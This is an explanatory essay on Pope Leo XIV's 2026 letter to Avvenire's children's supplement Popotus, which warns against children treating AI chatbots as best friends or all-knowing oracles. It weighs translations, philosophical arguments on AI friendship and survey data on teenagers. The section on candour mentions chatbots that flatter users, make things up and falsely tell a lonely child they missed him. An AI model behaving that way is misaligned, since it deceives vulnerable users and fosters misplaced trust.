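# Pope Leo XIV's warning that children should not see chatbots as friends

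## The letter to Popotus and what it says

On 22 March 2026, the Italian Catholic daily *Avvenire* published a letter from Pope Leo XIV to mark thirty years of *Popotus*, its weekly supplement for children. In one sentence towards the end, Leo told adults not to let children believe that an AI chatbot can be a best friend or an "oracle of all knowledge". He warned that this belief dulls a child's intellect and capacity for relationships and numbs creativity and thinking. Catholic news services in several countries carried the sentence within days. Most, including the news digest CathNews (2026), presented it as a warning about friendship.

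Leo, born Robert Francis Prevost in Chicago, is the 267th pope by the Holy See's count and the first from the United States. On 10 May 2025, two days after his election, he told the cardinals that the Church had to respond to another industrial revolution, a digital one, and to the challenges that AI poses for human dignity, justice and work, as Victoria Cardiel of the Catholic broadcaster EWTN recalls in *Pope Leo XIV warns children should not look to chatbots for friendship*. He had chosen his papal name largely because Leo XIII wrote the Church's best-known response to the first industrial revolution, in 1891. On 12 May he told journalists that AI must serve the good of all, according to Rome Reports' *VATICAN Confidential*. In June he warned that AI could harm the intellectual, neurological and spiritual development of the young, a subject that AP already counted among his priorities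 in *Pope Leo XIV flags AI impact on kids' intellectual and spiritual development*.

### Chatbots, language models and companions

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Early chatbots picked their replies from scripts. Today's run on large language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. Engineers then train them further to answer helpfully. When a child types a message, the model receives it with the conversation so far and builds a reply piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. Leo does not define "chatbot" in the *Popotus* letter, but in a message on communications that the Holy See Press Office (2026) released in January, he wrote specifically about chatbots built on large language models.

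An AI companion is a chatbot that its makers design, or its users treat, mainly as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT is meant for questions and tasks. The distinction is loose, because the same assistant can help a child with fractions and then respond to an account of a bad day at school. Leo writes only of "AI chatbots", so his warning covers both kinds. It should cover both, because a child looking for a friend may well not look for a product sold as one.

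### The newspaper and its readers

Leo addressed the letter to Marco Girardo, the editor of *Avvenire*, which belongs to the Italian Bishops' Conference. The first issue of *Popotus* came out on 23 March 1996, according to Vatican News, the Holy See's news service. Press accounts differ slightly on the letter's date. AsiaNews (2026), a Catholic agency that covered the letter on the day it appeared, reports that it was dated 19 March and published on 22 March. The news site Zeale dates it 23 March, the anniversary of the first issue. AsiaNews's date is more plausible, since a letter already published on the 22nd can hardly date from the 23rd.

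*Popotus* brings current events to children. Reports on the letter don't give the readers' ages, but they mention that Leo also had in mind the supplement's early readers, who are now in their thirties. Someone who was thirty-nine in March 2026 was nine when the first issue appeared, so the paper probably began with children of primary-school age. Zeale describes parents and teachers going through the news with the children, and Leo used the letter to reach these adults too, which helps explain why a greeting to a children's paper contains instructions for grown-ups.

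### From war to chatbots

The fullest English account is the Vatican News report, which the Vietnamese Catholic site Nhip Cau Tam Giao (2026) reposted in full. Leo thanks the newspaper for telling children about encouraging current events and also bad ones, from which they can learn not to repeat old mistakes.

Leo then turns to war, writing that perhaps adults can be converted only by looking into the "lost eyes" of children caught in it. He means conversion in the religious sense, a turning away from wrong. AsiaNews and Zeale both translate the phrase as "bewildered eyes", which is less bleak and perhaps closer to how a small child looks at something it cannot understand. The letter appeared on a Sunday, as the U.S.-Israeli war on Iran was entering its fourth week. Reuters' *Pope Leo calls war in Middle East a ‘scandal’ to humanity* (2026) reports that Leo used his midday address that day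 to call the deaths in the Middle East a scandal to the whole human family.

Leo then addresses the children directly and asks them to lend adults their gaze. He tells them that the world's beauty can be restored and that they can help older people to see it. He says they will discover and make new things as they grow up, but should hold on to some of what they have now: trust in the people who love them, love as a language everyone understands, a smile that disarms, the courage to apologise, and the beauty of making peace. Leo does not connect this list with chatbots, but everything on it happens between people, and it is the closest the letter comes to describing the relationships he wants to protect.

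Leo draws on Jesus's saying that nobody enters the kingdom of heaven without becoming like a child. He describes childlikeness as a key to seeing what is essential, not a step backwards, and says it can yield surprising answers to very hard questions. He asks everyone, including adults, to keep a "childlike outlook on reality" in order to "remain human".

Leo discusses chatbots in the part of the letter addressed to parents and teachers. He thanks them for their care and observes that children and adults educate each other. Adults must therefore, he says, protect the young from "an inhuman idea of information and education". He adds that everybody needs to keep learning in the age of AI, and warns against treating chatbots as best friends or oracles. He then urges adults to safeguard childhood and guide children's growth so that the young can take a leading part in renewing the world.

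AI takes up very little of the letter. In the passages the press quotes, only two sentences mention it, one about everyone's need for continuing education and one warning about chatbots. Vatican News focused its English headline on the eyes of children in war, and Zeale also opened with war. AsiaNews included the letter in a story about Leo's Sunday address. EWTN led with the chatbots, as did the Catholic site Aleteia in *Pope to parents* (2026). Someone who saw only these last two headlines would think the letter was about technology.

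Leo's brief warning comes just after he speaks of an inhuman idea of information and education, and the child who takes a chatbot for a best friend and an oracle looks like his example of where that idea leads. Wojciech Rogacin (2026), a Vatican News journalist whose report Poland.us published in English, makes the link explicit by opening the warning with "Therefore". None of the other translators uses that word, so the connection rests mainly on where the warning appears.

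### One sentence in several translations

The English wording of the letter comes from press translations, some closer to the Italian than others. EWTN's version was translated from the Spanish of its sister agency ACI Prensa, and Rogacin's probably passed through Polish. There are fewer independent versions than headlines, because CathNews took its story from EWTN, as did the diocesan magazine that ran Catholic News Agency's *Pope Leo XIV warns children should not look to chatbots for friendship* (2026). The table compares the wordings where possible.

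| Version | How the belief arises | What the oracle knows | The social faculty at risk | Verbs for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vatican News | "come to believe" | "all knowledge" | "capacity for relationships" | dulling, numbing |
| Cardiel | "end up believing" | "all knowledge" | "capacity for relationships" | dulling, numbing |
| AsiaNews | "end up believing" | "all knowledge" | "capacity for relationships" | dulling, numbing |
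| Zeale | "end up believing" | "all knowledge" | "interpersonal skills" | dulling, dulling |
| Rogacin | "begin to believe" | "all knowledge" | "relational abilities" | weakening, dulling |
| Aleteia | "come to believe" | "universal knowledge" | "relational capacity" (paraphrase) | weaken, dulling, "numb" |

EWTN's text was translated through Spanish and still matches the AsiaNews version almost word for word, so the substance of the sentence is not in much doubt. The most interesting difference is between "capacity for relationships" and "interpersonal skills". A psychologist can test skills, for instance by watching how children settle a quarrel. A capacity for relationships might also include a readiness to trust other people or put up with them, which would be a greater loss and harder to measure. Most of the translators chose the broader phrase.

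"Best friends" appears in every version of the sentence, but headlines tended to drop "best". Aleteia told parents not to let kids think chatbots are "friends", and EWTN and Poland.us wrote of "friendship". The letter's wording is narrower. It plainly describes a boy who tells a chatbot what he tells nobody else, but not obviously a girl who has three close friends at school and jokingly calls a chatbot her friend as well. Still, the headlines did not misrepresent Leo's general view. In the Holy See Press Office's English text of his January message, he had already criticised naive reliance on AI as an all-knowing "friend" and an "oracle", without "best".

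Some of the coverage also shifted the warning from what children believe about chatbots to how they use them. In Leo's sentence, the harm follows when adults let children believe something about chatbots. Cardiel summarises this as a warning about "reliance", and Aleteia as one about "over-reliance on AI". Read strictly, the sentence does not apply to a child who checks spellings with a chatbot and thinks of it as a talking dictionary. It also does not apply to a child who knows the chatbot is a machine but still spends every evening with it, and it is hard to imagine Leo being content with that. The summaries are probably faithful to his intention, but they go a little beyond his words.

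Taken apart, the sentence contains four claims:

- Children may come to believe that a chatbot can be their best friend, and they would be mistaken.
- Children may come to believe that a chatbot is an oracle that knows everything, and they would be mistaken about this as well.
- These beliefs dull children's intellect and their capacity for relationships.
- These beliefs numb children's creativity and thinking.

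Surveys can only partly test the claims about friends and oracles, because these concern what a friend is and what it takes to know something, as well as what children think. The claims about dulling and numbing concern cause and effect, so evidence could support them or count against them. Leo names intellect and relationships together, as if both mistakes harmed both, rather than linking the false friend only to relationships and the false oracle only to thinking. He puts all four claims under a moral demand, "we must not allow", where "we" means adults, and he does not blame the children.

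As far as the translations show, Leo sets no minimum age for using chatbots and does not ask parents to ban them. He names no product or company, does not distinguish companion apps from homework helpers, and cites no study for the harms he describes. These omissions are unsurprising in an anniversary greeting to a children's paper, but anyone who quotes the letter to support a particular rule, or as proof that chatbots damage children, is adding something of their own. For example, the principle in Aleteia's summary box that AI should assist learning and not replace relationships is a reasonable gloss on Leo's thinking, but Aleteia's editors wrote it.

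### How much authority the letter has

Popes write to newspapers fairly often and tend to use the occasion to make a point, as Leo did in his letter to *Popotus*. In March 2025 Pope Francis (2025), who was ill at the time, answered a message of support from the editor of *Corriere della Sera* and asked him to amplify his call for peace and disarmament. *Pope to Italian newspaper* (2026), on the blog Clerical Whispers, reports that in January 2026 Leo congratulated *Il Foglio*, another Italian daily, on its own thirtieth anniversary and shared some thoughts on a free press.

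An encyclical, by contrast, is a formal teaching letter from a pope to the whole Church, and one of the weightiest documents he issues. Leo published one on AI and the human person, *Magnifica Humanitas*, two months after the letter to *Popotus*. The Vatican's records give some idea of the difference in status. The Holy See Press Office included a message for the International Day of Mathematics in its March 2026 bulletin but not the letter to *Popotus*, which is also missing from the Holy See's online lists of Leo's letters and messages for the year. Neither list includes the letter to *Il Foglio* either, so the omission seems to follow from the type of text and gives no reason to doubt that Leo wrote the *Popotus* letter, which Vatican News reported at length.

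The letter gives Catholic parents serious advice from the Pope but creates no new rule, so a parent who lets a ten-year-old use a chatbot does not break Church law. Still, Catholics are supposed to weigh more than the type of document. The Second Vatican Council, an assembly of bishops in the 1960s, taught in its constitution *Lumen Gentium* that a pope's mind also shows in how he speaks and how often he repeats a teaching. By that measure, the sentence about chatbots counts for more than its place in a children's supplement suggests, because Leo had used the same images, the friend and the oracle, two months earlier in a message to the whole Church.

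## Whether a chatbot can be a friend

In the letter to *Popotus*, Leo assumes that a chatbot is not anyone's best friend. He gave his reasons in his message of January 2026, in the encyclical that May, and in remarks to young people at a Rome parish in November. He never put them in order, but together they make a fairly complete argument. Philosophers were disputing most of its steps before ChatGPT existed.

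### Leo's reasons

Pope Leo XIV discusses AI in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, his first annual message for the Church's World Day of Social Communications. He starts from old Greek and Latin words for a person. The Greek one means "face," and he traces the Latin one to the sound of a voice. He writes that we meet people through their faces and voices. AI systems now simulate both, along with empathy and friendship, and so they intrude on relationships between people as well as on the supply of information.

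A chatbot adapts to its user from one message to the next and imitates human feelings, which Leo calls "simulating a relationship". The relationship looks like friendship or care, although the chatbot may feel and intend nothing. Leo admits that this can be entertaining, but he thinks it deceives people, especially the most vulnerable. He complains that chatbots are excessively "affectionate" and always available, so they can become "hidden architects of our emotional states". He suggests that regulation could protect people from becoming emotionally attached to them.

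Leo writes that people who replace their relationships with AI systems that catalogue their thoughts surround themselves with "a world of mirrors" in their own "image and likeness". The second phrase comes from Genesis, where God makes human beings in his image. In this world, people no longer meet others, who are "always different from ourselves" and with whom they have to learn to get along. Leo concludes that there can be no friendship without others.

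In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) adds that AI systems often surpass people in speed and computation but have no body, feel no joy or pain, and do not know "from within" what friendship means. He concedes that imitated advice, friendship and even love can be "at times genuinely helpful", a concession he does not make in the letter to *Popotus*. Still, he writes that simulated words create only the appearance of a relationship, and that less discerning users may falsely believe they have a bond with "a real personal subject".

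Much of this was in Church teaching before Leo's election. In January 2025, under Pope Francis, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et nova*, a long note on artificial and human intelligence. It describes AI as "a tool, not a person" and says human beings are made for authentic relationships, which AI can only simulate.

Leo spoke most plainly on 29 November 2026, the first Sunday of Advent, when he visited a parish in Acilia, on the edge of Rome. A 22-year-old named Davide asked him about violence in the world and in everyday relationships. Leo XIV (2026), in *Visita pastorale alla Parrocchia di San Carlo da Sezze ad Acilia*, answered that violence and words of hatred make it hard to find Christ. He also talked about chatbots. Collins (2026), in *Chatbots can't be real friends, Pope Leo tells young people in Rome*, reports that Leo had seen a worrying statistic about young people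 who call a chatbot their best friend. "We are deceiving ourselves," Leo told them. He said chatbots can read what people write and "draw conclusions", but they are "not conscious", and the real friends were the other young people in the room. A true friend, he said, tells no lies, makes nothing up, accepts you as you are and "also invites you to grow".

The argument, then, goes roughly like this:

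1. A friend is a real other who can want your good.
2. A friend tells you the truth and helps you to grow.
3. A chatbot imitates feeling and concern without having them.
4. So a child who counts a chatbot as a best friend is mistaken.

The claims about goodwill and imitation are enough to support Leo's conclusion. If a friend must be able to want what is good for you, and a chatbot wants nothing, then no chatbot is a friend, even if its answers are truthful. The claim about truth and growth gives Leo a separate argument, which would apply even to a chatbot that had feelings, if it flattered its users.

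Leo also gives friendship a religious meaning, and told the young people that the truth in an authentic friendship is Jesus. Baggot (2025) gives the theological background in *The Quest for Connection in AI Companions*: human beings are made in the image of a God who is himself a Trinity of relations, so they find fulfilment in healthy ties with God and neighbour. But a reader who believes none of this can still judge the four steps.

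Leo's conclusion also varies in strength. In the letter he wrote only of *best* friends, but in Acilia he denied that chatbots are friends at all. The weaker claim, in the letter, is much easier to defend.

### Someone who wants your good

Most philosophers of friendship still begin with Aristotle, who sorts friendships by what holds them together. Friends of utility are useful to each other, like neighbours who take turns driving their children to school. Friends of pleasure enjoy each other's company. Friends of virtue admire each other's character, and each wants good things for the other for the other's own sake. Aristotle considers only these friendships complete.

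By that standard, hardly any nine-year-old has a best friend. Aristotle observed that the young make friends for pleasure, and that they make and drop them quickly. But he held that any friendship requires goodwill on both sides, and that both must know of it. It would be absurd, he says, to wish a bottle of wine well; at most you want it to keep so that you can drink it. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian on whom Catholic teaching draws heavily, adopted both the wine example and the requirement that goodwill be returned. He also held that friendship must rest on something the two share.

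According to *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, modern philosophers widely accept that friendship needs some kind of reciprocity, but they dispute whether it also needs empathy, shared interests, authenticity or equality. Leo's idea of a friend as someone who can want your good is therefore close to the least controversial one he could have chosen.

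The philosopher John Danaher thinks a machine could meet even Aristotle's highest standard of friendship, virtue friendship. He wrote about robots, but his reasoning also applies to chatbots. In a 2017 essay for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, he first set out his opponents' case that machines can't offer the four things such a friendship requires: mutuality (each shares the other's values and wishes the other well), authenticity (each is what they seem), equality (neither has power over the other) and diversity (they share many sides of life).

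The objection about diversity is the easiest to answer. A tennis partner you never see off the court shares only one activity with you, whereas a chatbot will discuss many subjects in a single evening. Inequality is not a major obstacle either, especially for a Catholic, since Aquinas describes charity as a friendship between human beings and God. The objections about mutuality and authenticity are harder to answer because both seem to depend on what goes on inside the chatbot.

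Danaher replies that we can't fully know a human friend's feelings or intentions either. *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, sets out his argument. In ordinary friendships we rely on what Danaher calls "certain consistent performances", such as turning up, remembering, consoling and keeping a secret. If these are enough between people, it would be arbitrary to demand more from a robot that performs equally well. In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), Danaher concludes that people can reasonably regard robots as virtue friends.

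His critics object to the step in his argument from how we recognise goodwill to what goodwill is. The philosopher Alexis Elder revives Aristotle's comparison of false friends to counterfeit coins. A counterfeit coin is still counterfeit even if every shopkeeper accepts it. Similarly, someone who discovers that a friend of ten years was a paid actor concludes that the friendship was never real.

Danaher is right that we rely on performances, but how far we can rely on them depends on where they come from. A child has good reason to think that the girl at the next desk has feelings like her own, because they have the same kind of body and grew up in much the same way. Engineers train a chatbot on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it affectionate, so it would probably produce affectionate sentences whether or not it felt any affection. Its kind words are therefore weaker evidence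 of goodwill than the same words from a classmate. A defender of Danaher could reply that actors slip, and that a difference no behaviour could ever reveal is not worth worrying about, but what we know about a chatbot's training is evidence too.

The philosopher Hendrik Kempt makes a similar argument to Danaher's and adds that the debate hardly matters to people who already regard an AI as their friend. The Oxford essay dismisses this point as largely irrelevant, which seems right because people can be wrong about who their friends are, as children often discover.

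In a friendship, the child must also be able to be a friend to the chatbot. Aristotle's wine drinker can't be a friend to the wine, because nothing is good for the wine itself. If a chatbot has no good of its own, a child can't be a friend to it either. She can thank it, or apologise for shouting at it, but she can't do it a favour. That seems a real loss, because much of childhood friendship is lending things, sticking up for each other and making up after a quarrel.

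Leo's image of the mirrors is more open to challenge. A language model is trained on the writing of millions of people, and in that sense it differs from a nine-year-old far more than her classmates do. It can tell her about Mongolia or correct her spelling, so it does more than reflect her. Leo's point holds only if "different" means having wants of one's own. A classmate may be tired, prefer football or have taken offence at something, and the child has to adjust, whereas a chatbot adjusts to her. Its makers could program it to sulk and insist on football, but if they designed that behaviour for her benefit, it would still be a service to her.

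Helen Ryland takes a middle position in *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It*. She argues that friendship comes in degrees and that people could in theory already have some degree of it with social robots. Danaher makes a similar fallback argument that even if robots can't be virtue friends, they can fill other friendly roles and enrich friendships between people. If either is right, Leo went too far in Acilia when he said that chatbots are not friends. What his letter says about best friends would still hold, because a best friend is at the top of any such scale and nothing in Ryland's view puts a chatbot there.

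### Candour without friendship

Leo's test of truth and growth seems at first to be the one chatbots most clearly fail. They sometimes make things up, and they tend to agree with and flatter their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Aristotle described the flatterer as a friend in an inferior position, or someone who pretends to be one.

These are faults of particular products, however, and engineers can reduce them. Suppose a ten-year-old girl shows a story to a chatbot trained to be candid. It tells her that the ending comes from a film and the middle drags, and it suggests that she write the scene she skipped. Her best friend has told her the story is brilliant, so the chatbot has been more truthful and done more to help her grow.

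Hardly anyone would conclude that the chatbot is the better friend. A strict swimming coach can also tell children the truth and help them improve without being their friend, so candour isn't enough for friendship. It may not be necessary either, since nine-year-olds fib to each other and stay friends. Leo was describing what a friend should be, and plenty of human friends fall short of that.

He also mentioned acceptance, which is harder for a candid chatbot to claim it offers. Being accepted usually means something because the other person has noticed who you are, and a chatbot would have welcomed anyone who opened the app. A mother also accepts her son whatever he is like, but she would notice if a different boy took his place.

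Candour becomes more awkward when it covers what the chatbot tells a child about itself. A lonely boy might open an app on Monday and read that it missed him all weekend. An ordinary chatbot computes a reply when a message arrives and does nothing for that user between messages, so the claim is false whether or not machines can be conscious. A fully candid chatbot would never make it. If the boy asked whether they were best friends, it would have to answer that it is a program and that nobody has good grounds for thinking it cares about him. A chatbot that did well on Leo's test of truthfulness would therefore tell the child not to count it as a best friend.

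### Whether anything lies behind the words

In the encyclical, Leo is confident that AI systems have no experiences and no body, and that what people call their "learning" is a statistical adjustment to data and feedback, without inner growth. The Vatican note emphasizes the body more. It treats an emotion as the way a whole person relates to the world, with the body playing a central part, and it includes understanding another person's silences in true empathy. By that definition, a chatbot can't have empathy, because it isn't a person and has no body.

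But a definition alone can't settle much, and the emphasis on the body fits poorly with older Catholic thought. Aquinas believed that angels have no bodies or bodily passions but still love, because he located this kind of love in the will. In his view, a chatbot could be a friend without bodily passions, but it would need, above all, a mind and a will.

The encyclical also contains a tension. Just before he declares that AI systems feel neither joy nor pain, Leo writes that everyone, including their designers, has "only a limited understanding" of how they work. He calls them more "cultivated" than built and says that their internal representations remain unknown. He may well be right on both counts, but someone who accepts that the systems' inner workings are unknown should probably be a little less sure that they lack joy and pain.

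Researchers are less sure whether AI could be conscious. In 2023 a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long listed features that are important in leading theories of consciousness, such as a shared workspace through which different parts of a mind exchange information. They checked AI systems against the list and found no strong candidate for consciousness among those existing at the time, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who is more sceptical, argued in 2025 that consciousness probably depends on being alive, in which case better software would not produce it.

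Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues published a survey of 582 AI researchers in 2025. The median respondent gave a 1 per cent chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed by 2024, and a 25 per cent chance that they would exist by 2034. The researchers answered in 2024, before the current generation of models, and expertise in building AI doesn't make anyone an expert on consciousness, for which there is no agreed test. Still, their answers suggest that AI researchers mostly agreed with Leo about the chatbots of the time but thought later systems might have subjective experience.

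Leo could adjust his argument slightly to allow for this uncertainty. He could claim that nobody has good reason to believe a chatbot is concerned for a child, rather than that it has no such concern. His conclusion would then be that a child who counts a chatbot as a best friend is trusting in goodwill for which there is no good evidence. Adults who encouraged that trust would still be doing something wrong, much as they would if they vouched for a stranger.

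Even a conscious chatbot might not be a child's friend. It might be bored by her, or have experiences that had nothing to do with her. People could not tell from its friendly sentences whether it cared about her, since its training would have produced them anyway. The argument would fail only if a chatbot cared about this particular child and people had some way of knowing it.

Danaher's supporters could instead argue that goodwill needs no feelings. A chatbot trained to promote a child's good does, in a sense, aim at her good. This is probably the best reply to Leo, and his own tradition leaves some room for it, since Aquinas held that angels love without passions. But the goodwill may belong only to the chatbot's makers, just as the goodwill behind a seat belt belongs to engineers who want children in general to be safe and have never heard of the child wearing it. Philosophers disagree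 about whether a chatbot's aims could ever become its own, as a friend's are, and a child has no means of answering that question.

### Belief and make-believe

If Leo is right about chatbots, a child who believes a chatbot is her best friend is mistaken, but not every child who calls a chatbot her best friend believes it. Ruby Hornsby draws this distinction in a philosophical thesis on friendships between people and robots. In her view, users who hold a certain kind of belief that they are friends with a robot are delusional, while others are playing a game in which they only imagine the friendship. She thinks each case raises its own ethical concerns.

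The sentence in *Popotus* is about belief, so a boy who calls a chatbot his best friend in play, as he might call himself a king, has made no mistake that needs correcting.

Children seem to care whether a potential friend has a mind. *The Minds That Matter* reports experiments in which children rated four robots. Three had some kind of mind, labelled "Mind", "Heart" and "Body" (roughly thinking, emotion and bodily sensation), and a control robot had none. The children wanted to be friends with each of the three more than with the control, by about one standard deviation, which is a large difference in psychology. Age made no significant difference. These were robots, not chatbots, and wanting to befriend a robot isn't the same as believing it is a friend. But the result suggests that Leo is not forcing an adult's idea of friendship on children. If a child is drawn to a chatbot because she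 wrongly thinks it has feelings, she is mistaken by her own standards.

Believing and pretending are harder to tell apart with a chatbot than with a doll. A girl playing with a doll makes up both sides of the conversation and can stop whenever she likes. A chatbot produces its own side, and it may never remind her that this is a game unless its makers designed it to. Many children are probably somewhere in between, aware that the chatbot is a computer but still a bit hurt when it forgets their birthday.

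According to the Vatican note, the people who build AI often describe it in human terms. This encourages anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human feelings, intentions or a mind to something nonhuman. The note warns that children may learn to treat human relationships as transactions, the way one deals with a chatbot, and come to see a teacher as a mere dispenser of information.

In *Algor-etica e moral-algo in difesa dell'umano nell'era delle IA*, the Italian church lawyer Mioli (2026) proposes removing human-sounding language from what chatbots write and, more unusually, from what people write to them. Parents who tell a child to say "please" to a chatbot are teaching manners, but in Mioli's view they may also be teaching the child that the chatbot is a person.

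Leo later gave less weight to the false belief. In the encyclical he writes that where real bonds are lacking, people may "gradually lose the very desire" for human ties, and that this is a greater danger than taking a machine for a person. It could happen to a child who is only pretending, or to one who can explain accurately how a language model works. This explains what might go wrong better than the sentence in *Popotus* does, but it is a prediction about what happens to people, and it needs evidence that no argument about the meaning of friendship can provide.

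### Five comparisons

An imaginary friend fails Leo's tests completely, since no one else is there and any goodwill the friend shows is the child's own. Yet few parents worry when a four-year-old sets a place at the table for an invisible rabbit, because the child made the rabbit up and generally knows it. So Leo's concern about chatbots must involve more than children treating something as a friend when it isn't one. A company writes what a chatbot says, or at least trains the system that produces it, and the child may not know this.

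A pen friend whom a child has never met comes much closer to a chatbot on the surface, since the child only ever sees text. She sees no face and hears no voice, the two things with which Leo begins his January message, yet it would be odd to deny that the two are friends. Aristotle accepted that distance interrupts the activity of a friendship without ending the friendship, although he thought that a long absence could make people forget it. If the child learned after two years that a chatbot had written all the letters, she would surely feel that she had lost her friend, or had never had one, even though every word on the page was the same. This counts heavily against Danaher, because the performance was perfectly consistent but was not what she cared about.

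Dogs are the hardest case for Leo. A dog can't tell a child the truth or invite her to grow, except perhaps by needing her care. Aristotle and Aquinas both denied that anyone can be friends with a horse, and they would presumably have said the same of a dog. Yet children call dogs their best friends, and popes don't warn them against it. The likely reason is that a dog is clearly a separate being. It has feelings and a good of its own, and it can refuse to play.

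People notice when a companion isn't an independent being. In *"Cute Companion" or "Awful Thing"*, a study of attitudes to robot pets, 54 per cent of respondents did not think such robots inherently unsuitable as companions, but it was more common to question the idea than to accept it. One respondent remarked that real pets don't always want attention, and another that you can switch a robot pet off. A dog is clearly independent, though it can't hold a conversation, which chatbots do well. So independence seems to matter more to people than truth-telling does.

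A diary fits Leo's description of a mirror better than any chatbot does, because it holds only the child's own thoughts. She may also tell it what she tells nobody else. Anne Frank addressed hers to an imagined friend called Kitty. Nobody thinks she was deceived, and writing to Kitty evidently did her thinking no harm. A mirror is therefore not bad in itself, and Leo's complaint has to be about mirrors that take the place of other people. A chatbot, unlike a diary, also replies. A girl who writes in her diary that everyone at school hates her can reread the page a week later and find it exaggerated. If she tells a chatbot instead and it answers at once that this must be so painful, she may take the answer for a second opinion.

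The last case is a chatbot that remembers a boy for a year and then closes down, as companion services sometimes do. Its memory may consist of notes saved from earlier conversations and given to the language model with each new message, so it can refer to his hamster and his parents' separation. The boy is miserable when it shuts down. His grief is real, but it doesn't prove that he had a friend, because attachment is evidence about the person who feels it. *Are friends electric?*, a review of research on relationships between people and robots, describes soldiers who grew attached to bomb-disposal robots, and a Buddhist temple in Japan that held a ceremony in 2015 for robot dogs due for dismantling.

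It is a little hard to say what the boy has lost. During the year, the company may have replaced the underlying model with a newer one and kept the notes. If he never noticed, it isn't clear whether his friend was the old model, the new one or the notes. This puzzle doesn't arise with a classmate who moves to another city. She still exists, she may remember him too, and he can write to her. If the chatbot felt nothing, only the boy ever had the friendship, and only he can miss it. If it did feel something, the company has also wronged the chatbot, which is far worse than disappointing a customer.

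## How many children treat chatbots as friends

In Acilia, Leo said "a high percentage" of young people call a chatbot their best friend, but he did not say where he had seen the figure. Collins, who covered the visit for the Catholic news site Crux, pointed to a survey published in July 2025 by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children's use of media. In that survey, 31 per cent of US teenagers rated conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with real-life friends, but only 9 per cent said they used or saw an AI companion as a "friend or best friend". No large survey seems to have asked about best friends separately.

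### What the 31 per cent measures

Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 between 30 April and 14 May 2025. They asked how conversations with AI companions compare with conversations with "your real-life friends". Ten per cent found the AI conversations more satisfying, 21 per cent found them about the same, and 67 per cent found them less satisfying. Most of that last group found them much less satisfying.

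These percentages are of all the teenagers, including the 28 per cent who had never used an AI companion. Only 2 per cent skipped the question, so most of the non-users must have compared their friends with something they had never tried. If every non-user answered "less satisfying", about 43 per cent of users found AI conversations at least as good. The true figure for users is probably between 31 and 43 per cent, because people who have never tried a companion are likely to rate it lower than people who have.

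Even 43 per cent would be weak evidence of friendship. A girl who loves astronomy may have a better conversation about black holes with a chatbot than with her best friend, and still know who her best friend is.

Leo may have meant another figure, since he said he had seen the statistic "not long ago" and the Common Sense report was sixteen months old by then. The Independent reported a poll of 2,000 children aged 11 to 16 for the phone company Vodafone. The share of chatbot users who agreed that they would describe the chatbot as like a friend was, by coincidence, also 31 per cent. This is closer to what Leo said, but "like a friend" is much weaker than "my best friend".

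### From trying a chatbot to calling it a best friend

Trying a chatbot, using one for company, feeling that it is like a friend, and calling it a best friend are different things. News reports can easily treat them as the same, but Robb and Mann's own numbers differ considerably depending on which one is counted.

A Common Sense Media survey found that 72 per cent of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. The press release for the report, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), called companion use "mainstream teen behavior". But only 33 per cent of teenagers used companions for any social purpose, and they could choose more than one. Eighteen per cent practised conversation, 12 per cent sought emotional support, 12 per cent role-played and 8 per cent flirted or had romantic exchanges. Nine per cent chose "as a friend or best friend", which is about 95 teenagers,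 or one in eight of those who had ever used a companion. By comparison, 46 per cent thought of companions as a tool or program.

The answer combined friends with best friends, so it doesn't show how many teenagers would call a chatbot their best friend. The share could be anything up to 9 per cent, but it is probably well below that because most people have more friends than best friends. A teenager with no other friends, however, might well call a chatbot both.

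The survey's wording may have pushed the number up, because the researchers first told the teenagers that AI companions are "like digital friends or characters" and that they should count ChatGPT if they used it as a companion. But Robb and Mann acknowledge that teenagers may underreport behaviour they think others will disapprove of, which would lower the number. The sample is decent but not ideal, because 719 of the teenagers came from a panel built by random selection and the other 341 from a commercial panel that anyone might join. The researchers weighted the combined answers to match the US population.

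The teenagers' reported habits mostly fit the low figure. Among the 758 who used companions, 80 per cent spent more time with their friends than with AI, and 6 per cent did the opposite. But whatever the teenagers called the chatbot, Leo would worry that a third of users had at some time taken something important or serious to an AI companion instead of a real person, including 4 per cent who did so frequently.

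"A high percentage" is therefore hard to defend, at least for American teenagers in 2025. "A large number" would be easier to defend, since the United States has roughly 21 million people aged 13 to 17, and 9 per cent of them is nearly two million.

### Why other surveys give higher figures

*Me, myself and AI* (2025), the main British study, by the charity Internet Matters, surveyed 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 in April and May 2025 and found that 64 per cent had used an AI chatbot. Of these users, 35 per cent (about 22 per cent of all the children surveyed) agreed that talking to one is like talking to a friend. But when asked why they had talked to a chatbot, only 6 per cent of users (about 4 per cent of all the children) chose "I wanted a friend". Help with schoolwork was the most common reason, at 42 per cent, and 18 per cent were "just chatting".

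These answers don't conflict. A boy can ask about his homework, get a chatty reply and think that it was like texting a friend, though he may only be describing what was on his screen. Snapchat's chatbot, which 31 per cent of the children had used, appears in the list of chats just as a friend does.

The highest figure comes from Boston Children's Hospital. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) reports that 46 per cent of US boys and 33 per cent of US girls see chatbots as a potential friend. The survey covered about 2,850 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France in November and December 2025. It included only teenagers who had already used a chatbot, which raises the percentages, and these percentages don't show how many already consider a chatbot a friend.

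The most recent large American survey is Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which covers 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. The fieldwork ran from 18 to 26 March 2026, so some children answered on the day *Avvenire* published Leo's letter. The researchers asked children whom they would talk to first about their feelings or personal problems. Fifty-six per cent chose a trusted adult, 32 per cent a friend and 5 per cent an AI chatbot. This question may be a better guide to best friends than asking about them directly, because a best friend is often the person a child tells first, though plenty of children with a best friend would still go to their mother.

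| What children said | Who answered | Share | Survey |
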